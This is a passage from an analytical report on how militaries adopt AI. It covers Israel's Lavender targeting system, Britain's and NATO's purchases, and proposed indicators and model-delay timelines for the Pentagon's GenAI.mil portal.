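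The two best-known systems are the Gospel, which recommends buildings as targets, and Lavender, which scores people. Probasco and colleagues class both with the American Maven as decision-support tools. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to them, Lavender scored people in Gaza on how closely they resembled known militants and at one point marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. A check of a sample had found it wrong about 10 per cent of the time. In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

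If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each name could catch very few of these errors, and at that rate could have approved all 37,000 names in a little over 200 hours.

The army disputes this account. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one, and described Lavender as a database that helps analysts compare sources. It said its rules follow international law and require analysts to verify each target independently. The two accounts differ mainly over how officers used the software. A database that ranks names amounts to a target list unless somebody investigates each name. Israel has not published records that would show which account is correct, and the officers spoke anonymously.

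Little seems to have slowed adoption inside the Israeli forces once the war began. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that by March 2024 the military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI was nearly 200 times its pre-war level. The clearest constraint came from abroad in September 2025, when Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of the defence ministry. The Guardian and its partners had reported that Israel was using the company's cloud to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Early adoption had not protected Israel from surprise when Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, though its intelligence services were among the most technically advanced in the world.

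### Britain's review and its contracts

The British government's Strategic Defence Review, published in June 2025, called for a rapid shift towards autonomy and AI, and gave the war in Ukraine as a main reason. It recommended that the Ministry of Defence spend at least 10 per cent of its equipment budget on novel technology every year, and sign contracts for quick commercial purchases within three months. The government promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" that would connect any sensor to any weapon by 2027.

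British forces have moved more slowly than the review suggests. The army tested Asgard, a network that uses AI to find and strike targets faster, during an exercise in Estonia in May 2025. But the government missed its own autumn 2025 deadline for the investment plan meant to fund the review. Without it, officials could announce programmes but found it harder to commit money to them over several years.

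The largest known British AI purchases have gone to Palantir, the American company that builds Maven. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence and Palantir announced a partnership worth up to £750 million over five years. Around the end of the year the ministry gave Palantir a three-year contract worth about £240 million without a competition. A direct award is quick, but this one also shows how hard it has become for the ministry to choose another supplier, since its staff already used Palantir's software. In return, Palantir promised to invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain, which made it easier for ministers to defend buying from abroad.

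Litnarovych reports in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* that Ukraine has offered to share its drone technology with Britain. A state at peace could gain years of battlefield learning this way, with a fraction of Ukraine's losses and spending. The offer suggests that the first force to learn something does not necessarily keep the benefit to itself, at least among friendly states.

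### NATO's six-month purchase

NATO, whose purchases often take years, completed its purchase of the Maven Smart System in March 2025. Its procurement agency said the deal had taken six months from defining the requirement and was one of the quickest in the alliance's history. The system went to the headquarters of Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations, and officials planned to have it in use within 30 days. NATO did not disclose the price.

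NATO bought Maven quickly largely because the Americans had already developed and tested it. Maven was more than seven years old by then, and the US Army had used it in repeated exercises. NATO moved later than the United States had, but early by its own standards. Its choice also had a practical advantage, since allied staffs would use much the same software as the Americans they would fight beside.

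Some European governments would rather wait for a supplier they control. France began work on its own military data platform, Artemis, in 2017 to avoid depending on companies such as Palantir. Around the time Britain awarded its £240 million contract, the French armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement with the French AI company Mistral, whose models the ministry can run on French infrastructure. A domestic product may arrive later and perform worse. Preferring one also protects French jobs.

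Events in 2026 gave France a better argument than jobs for waiting for a domestic supplier. The US administration ordered its own agencies to stop using Claude, and in June it used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market. An ally whose headquarters relied on such a model could lose it over a dispute in Washington that didn't involve the ally. Waiting for a domestic supplier reduces that risk, but it means using a weaker tool for a few years.

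### War, fear or capacity

Some states may adopt AI earlier than others because they are at or close to war, fear a strong rival, or have the capacity to absorb new technology.

| Case | Closeness to war | Main rival | Clearest case of early adoption | Main brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | No war for over four decades | United States | Many small trials, with use unknown | Data, networks and trust |
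| Ukraine | Fighting for survival | Russia | Drone guidance, widely used | Scale, and many incompatible systems |
| Israel | Repeated wars | Hamas, Hezbollah and Iran | Target generation by 2021 | Foreign suppliers |
| Britain | At peace | Russia | Data software and trials | Money and late plans |
| NATO | At peace | Russia | Maven, bought in six months | Members' wish for their own suppliers |

Fear of a rival is the weakest predictor of how fast a country adopts AI, because it is present in every case. Britain and Ukraine both fear Russia, yet they have moved at very different speeds. Fear does help explain what a force asks for. The PLA's interest in tracking American warships would be hard to understand without it. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises an essay in which CSET researchers describe a cycle of Washington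 and Beijing pushing each other to adopt new technology, and add that any advantage may be short-lived.

Closeness to war better explains early adoption. Ukraine, Russia and Israel have put AI into weapons and targeting faster and on a larger scale than Britain has. In war, delay does more harm and militaries learn quickly whether a tool works. But closeness to war does not fully explain why the United States moved early. It began Project Maven in 2017, when it was fighting insurgents who had no comparable technology, and opened GenAI.mil more than two months before the war with Iran.

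Capacity explains some of the differences in adoption that war does not. Wealth alone does not make adoption fast, since Britain is far richer than Ukraine but has moved more slowly. Ukraine had seven drone companies in 2022 and about 500 three years later, and its buying system lets front-line units choose what they buy. Its forces also had few established drone programmes to protect. NATO's headquarters overcame its low capacity by importing a finished system from an ally.

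Adoption depends as much on the kind of AI as on the kind of state. War seems to drive the adoption of narrow systems, such as drone guidance. Armed forces, including those that have not fought for decades, get language models soon after civilians do. The PLA asked for DeepSeek within about two months of R1's release, when Chinese companies and local governments were also rushing to install it. Military clerks in China may want chatbots for the same reason as those in the United States.

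A handful of cases cannot settle which explanation is best, and these are not independent. Britain, NATO and the United States buy from the same company, Ukraine and Russia copy each other every few months, and Chinese officers study what the Pentagon publishes. People also chose to write about these cases because something happened there. A fairer test would include states such as Taiwan and South Korea, which have a dangerous neighbour but are not in open war with it. If they adopted AI as quickly as Ukraine, fear would be enough to explain the speed. If they moved at Britain's pace, it would suggest that most armed forces hurry only once they are at war.

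## Indicators that early-adoption incentives are being acted on

Officials can buy the same chatbot and give the same speech about it whether they fear China or want less paperwork. To tell whether a defence body is acting on an incentive to adopt AI early, outsiders therefore need indicators, meaning observable measures that would differ if it were not doing so.

A good indicator is hard to fake, so an agency cannot score well on it without adopting anything. It would also look different if the incentive were absent, and testing this usually means comparing the agency with one that has no rival. Outsiders can also check it themselves, because an agency that has promised Congress it will move quickly has little reason to announce that it is slow.

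Speeches are weak evidence that governments are acting on incentives to adopt AI early, because an official who only wanted a bigger budget would give the same ones. Contract ceilings are public, but they are only slightly better evidence because they don't commit the government to spending the money. In 2025 the Pentagon advertised ceilings totalling $800 million and committed one per cent of that.

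User counts seem to be a better indicator because people have to log in to be counted, but their superiors can order them to. Gavin Kliger, the Pentagon's chief data officer, called GenAI.mil's growth "organic" in Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) and said the department did not prescribe how staff use AI. Yet Military Times (2026) reported that a Navy memo of January 2026 had made GenAI.mil the required platform for generative AI on sensitive unclassified work and told commands to move to it by 30 April. DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reported that all but one of the branches had made it their main AI platform by early February. Google says the portal gained a million users in its first month. It had 1.3 million by late April, so it added only about 300,000 in the next three and a half months. Orders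 to log in would explain that pattern at least as well as enthusiasm would.

### Ten better indicators

None of these indicators fully meets all three conditions, but each is harder to fake than a speech. The readings are for the United States unless the table lists another country.

| Indicator | What it measures | Where the data come from | Strong evidence | Weak evidence | Current reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
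| Days from a model's public release to official use | Speed of access | Announcements that name the version | Under 30 days, repeatedly, for a supplier's best model | One quick release, or a preview | About 56 days for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 179 for GPT-5.4 |
| Share of requested AI money that Congress appropriates and the Pentagon then obligates | Willingness to pay | Budget tables, spending acts, contract records | Most of the request survives, and officials commit it promptly | A large request or ceiling | Weak: most of the 2027 request depends on a bill that Congress has not passed |
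| Active use per user | Whether staff work with the tool | Portal logs, audits | Frequent use without orders | Total log-ins | Low on average, at about nine prompts a month |
| Moves from trial to a permanent budget line | Long-term commitment | Budget books | A line that lasts for years and replaces an older tool | A new name on an old line | Strong for Maven, unproven for most other tools |
| Waivers of testing rules | Willingness to take risks for speed | Notices to Congress, auditors | Waivers for systems that matter most against a rival | Waivers for projects that are merely late | Wide powers, with the number of uses unknown |
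| Operational use before public release | The value of a short lead | Statements by developers and agencies | Missions that use an unreleased model | Safety tests only | Moderate: press reports describe such use at the NSA |
| AI in doctrine and exercises | Whether forces plan to fight with it | Doctrine, exercise reports | Units reorganise around the tool and practise losing it | A chatbot in an otherwise unchanged exercise | Strong for Maven, unclear elsewhere |
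| Cancellations after failure | Whether officials judge tools by results | Budget books, contract records | Officials end a weak project and move its money | Every trial "succeeds" | Hard to read, with few public cases |
| Adoption soon after a rival's move | Response to rivalry | Dates of both sides' deployments | A matching tool within months, for the same mission | A general mention of China | Strong for Russia and Ukraine, weak for American office tools |
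| Use after a free or discounted offer ends | Demand at full price | Renewals, price lists | Agencies stay and pay | Sign-ups during a free trial | Too early to tell |

File uploads show active use more clearly than log-ins do, because few people upload a document unless they want something done with it. CDO Magazine (2026) reported 6.9 million uploads by 1.3 million users in a little over five months, or about one per person per month. That is very little for a tool meant to change how staff work, though, as with prompts, a minority of users probably account for most uploads.

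When an agency drops an AI tool that fails and pays for one that works, it suggests that the agency badly needs the capability, since an agency that just wants to look modern has no reason to admit failure. Selection before purchase is weaker evidence of the same kind. Project Griffin aims to build AI agents that detect and respond to intruders on Army networks. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* reports that the Army received more than 100 submissions for the project, chose ten companies and then planned awards to two. It would be stronger evidence if the Army later dropped one of the winners because its agents did not work.

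### Counting the days to GenAI.mil

The monthly speed reports that Hegseth ordered go to senior officials, so outsiders have to work out the delay from public dates. They need the date a model version became available to the public and the date the same version became available to Pentagon staff on the portal.

GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with "Gemini for Government" and added "Grok for Government" on 31 August 2026. Either name can cover a succession of models, so the launches don't show how many models were involved. Three later versions do indicate a number, or at least a minimum.

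| Version | Public release | On GenAI.mil | Delay in days | Days over the 30-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Late April 2026 | About 56 | About 26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 179 | 149 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9 July 2026 | Not yet on 31 August 2026 | More than 53 | More than 23 |

Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public-sector business, told Nextgov that GenAI.mil users were "only eight weeks behind" commercial customers, who got the Gemini model in February. Salcedo (2026), in *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*, reported the Pentagon's announcement on 27 April, at least 58 days after the commercial release. But GenAI.mil users had already had a preview for several weeks. If the preview began four weeks before the full version, the delay was only 28 days and the Pentagon could claim to have met its target.

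The military's ChatGPT opened with GPT-5.4 and would "soon" get GPT-5.6 Terra, according to a person familiar with OpenAI's work cited in DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. (The person called the older model "5.4 Terra", apparently a slip, since OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.4 does not use that name.) OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 on 5 March, 179 days before the portal opened with it on 31 August. GPT-5.6 had been on general release since 9 July, 53 days before the opening, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

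The same Axios report describes Terra as a balance between Sol, the most powerful version of GPT-5.6, and Luna, the fastest. The promised update would therefore still leave Pentagon staff without OpenAI's best model. An office could meet a 30-day rule by installing only the smallest model in each new family, so a fair count has to compare equivalent models.

#### Security approval or contract?

None of the 179 days was due to contract delay. OpenAI's work for the government began with a Pentagon contract in June 2025, according to Breaking Defense. On 9 February 2026, 24 days before it released GPT-5.4, OpenAI announced that it would put a custom ChatGPT on GenAI.mil.

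Engineering and security checks took up the time. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a former defence official who took part in such tests calls the process "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency builds a separate environment, which means finding computing power, tracking what each user may see and compiling the data the model will use, while the NSA looks for ways an attacker could get into the environment or the model could get out of it.

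GPT-5.4 reached Amazon's government cloud in June, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (2026), at least 88 days after its public release. Roughly half of the delay between public release and the GenAI.mil launch therefore came before the model was on that cloud. An OpenAI manager expected the launch in early July, but it slipped by about eight weeks. The public dates do not show how the remaining time was divided between building the environment and testing it.

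Some of this work should not need repeating for each new version. Gemini was already on the portal when version 3.1 Pro came out, so its eight weeks are probably a better guide to future updates than ChatGPT's 179 days. Suppliers also seem to be getting faster. GPT-5.6 Terra reached the government cloud on 24 August, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). That was 46 days after its general release, about half the time GPT-5.4 took.

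Grok also arrived months late, and its delay is harder to explain. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon launches Musk's Grok for military use* dates the contract to more than a year before the launch, so the delay came after signing. The companies did not answer DefenseScoop's questions, and no public information shows whether security checks or something else caused the delay. Officials had planned to add Claude to GenAI.mil too, but the obstacle there was clearly the contract, because Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over its terms.

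The Pentagon signed with Google and OpenAI before Hegseth set the 30-day rule, so a model that arrives late does not necessarily mean the supplier broke a promise.

#### What the delay says about rivalry

Civilian agencies are a useful comparison for the Pentagon because most of them have no foreign enemy. Google planned to give Gemini 3.1 Pro to both the Pentagon and its customers across the federal workforce. Federal staff could get GPT-5.4 through Amazon's government cloud in June, more than two months before it appeared on GenAI.mil. Military data need stricter checks, so the Pentagon may have worked harder than civilian agencies even when it got a model at the same time or later. Still, by the end of August, Hegseth's rule had not visibly given his staff earlier access than civilian officials had.

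The 30-day limit appears to be much tighter than the United States needs to stay ahead of China on access to AI models. American companies lead Chinese ones by about eight months, and one Chinese military unit may have taken five to eight months to field DeepSeek's R1. If the Pentagon took six months to field a model, roughly the delay for GPT-5.4, American forces would still be using models seven to ten months ahead. If it took two months, their lead would be 11 to 14 months. This estimate is rough because it compares an office chatbot with a Chinese cyber training range.

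Early access in one part of government also does not guarantee it in another. While officials were approving the first partners to use GPT-5.6, as *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported, most Pentagon staff had no version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil.

### False signals

Old programmes can look like new adoption when officials rename or merge them. GAMECHANGER, an AI search tool for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, predates the current push to adopt AI. The War Department says the CDAO is retiring it and moving its data into GenAI.mil. A GAMECHANGER user who switches to GenAI.mil counts as a new user there, despite having already used AI to search the same documents.

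Spending on Advana, a data platform from Trump's first term, presents a similar problem. Another memo of January 2026 divided Advana into three programmes, including one called the War Data Platform. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes real changes, such as standard ways for AI agents to reach data across the department, but not all of the platform's budget is new spending on AI. Before treating growth as adoption, an analyst should subtract the money and users that the predecessor already had.

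Drones inflate the totals more because only a small part of their requested funding is for AI. Counting every airframe as AI would make spending to fix a shortage of cheap weapons look like a race for better algorithms. Listing onboard AI separately in budget tables would largely solve this.

Because of secrecy, public indicators probably understate adoption driven by rivalry. Public evidence is best for unclassified office tools, and OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov that they do not want to use GenAI.mil's models for combat. The tools a force would want first against China are more likely to run on classified networks, where outsiders cannot see versions or dates. A gap in the public record should therefore count as unknown. Disputes sometimes fill these gaps. Outsiders learned how much classified work had run on Claude partly because the Pentagon had to remove it and then report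 its progress. Congressional committees with access to secret programmes could apply the same indicators directly.

### Rivalry, supplier push or cost cutting

Genuine early adoption can result from rivalry, supplier push (purchases made mainly because companies promote their products), or a wish to save money. Some observations distinguish rivalry from the other two causes.

| What to observe | If rivalry drives adoption | If suppliers drive it | If cost cutting drives it |
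|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets a tool first | Units that would face the rival | Whoever accepts a cheap trial | Offices with the most routine work |
| What happens when discounts end | Agencies pay if the tool helps against the rival | Many agencies leave | Agencies stay if they save more than they pay |
| What happens when the rival advances | Purchases for the same mission speed up | Marketing changes more than buying does | Little changes |
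| When agencies without a foreign enemy adopt | Later | At about the same time | At about the same time |

The table does not list speed by itself as an indicator because all three motives can lead to fast adoption. A company wants its newest model in use quickly, and an office that expects savings wants them soon.

GenAI.mil fits a cost-cutting motive fairly well. DefenseScoop describes its purpose as reducing drudge work, and the examples that Kliger's team gave Nextgov match that description. A Navy recruiting office used Gemini to build a personnel database in three months instead of several years, with an estimated saving of ten weeks of labour a year. At the Defense Logistics Agency, a laboratory director used AI to cut the time for drafting work statements from weeks to hours, which helped secure $1 million in last-minute funding. Both gains would be worth having even without military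 rivalry with China.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for the whole federal government, offers a good test of how far suppliers are driving adoption. MeriTalk's *GSA Strikes First OneGov Deal With Small Business for AI Platform* reports that the GSA's agreements include a significant discount from OpenAI and, from a small company called US AI, two-week trials for $1 and up to 30 per cent off some licences. The GSA also runs a separate platform of its own, USAi, which gave agencies free access to several companies' models from August 2025. FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* reports that the platform began charging a fee plus the cost of use in September 2026. If most agencies leave, much of their earlier demand was for a free product.

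A GSA official argues that the platform spares agencies months of security approvals and lengthy trials. If agencies stay and pay for that reason, they are shorter of approved software than of good models. The ChatGPT delay suggests the same about the Pentagon.

Army Cyber Command's work on AI agents is better evidence of rivalry. A task force there began in April 2026 with agents for a few roles, such as exploitation analysts, who look for ways into a target's network. It has since mapped out a full team of agents to help run, defend and attack networks. MeriTalk reports that humans check all the agents' work and that commanders plan to loosen control as the agents prove reliable. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, justifies the effort by pointing out that attackers may use the same technology. His explanation fits this work, which is close to combat, much better than it would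 fit a chatbot for travel forms.

The timing is ambiguous, though, because Claude Mythos Preview also made AI hacking a practical concern in April. The Army may have been responding to an American product more than to anything China did. Chinese units that asked for DeepSeek soon after R1 came out may also have been responding to a domestic product more than to anything the United States did. A purchase is clearer evidence of rivalry when the rival has acted and no new product has appeared at home, as when Ukraine copied Russia's fibre-optic drones.

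The Pentagon's 2028 budget request should provide another test of whether fear of China is driving early adoption. From that year, the official in charge of each group of weapons and systems must set aside money for rapid upgrades, including new software, according to Holland & Knight. Fear of China will be a good explanation if the money goes disproportionately to submarines, long-range missiles and the networks that connect them, but not if it goes mostly to office software that banks are buying too.
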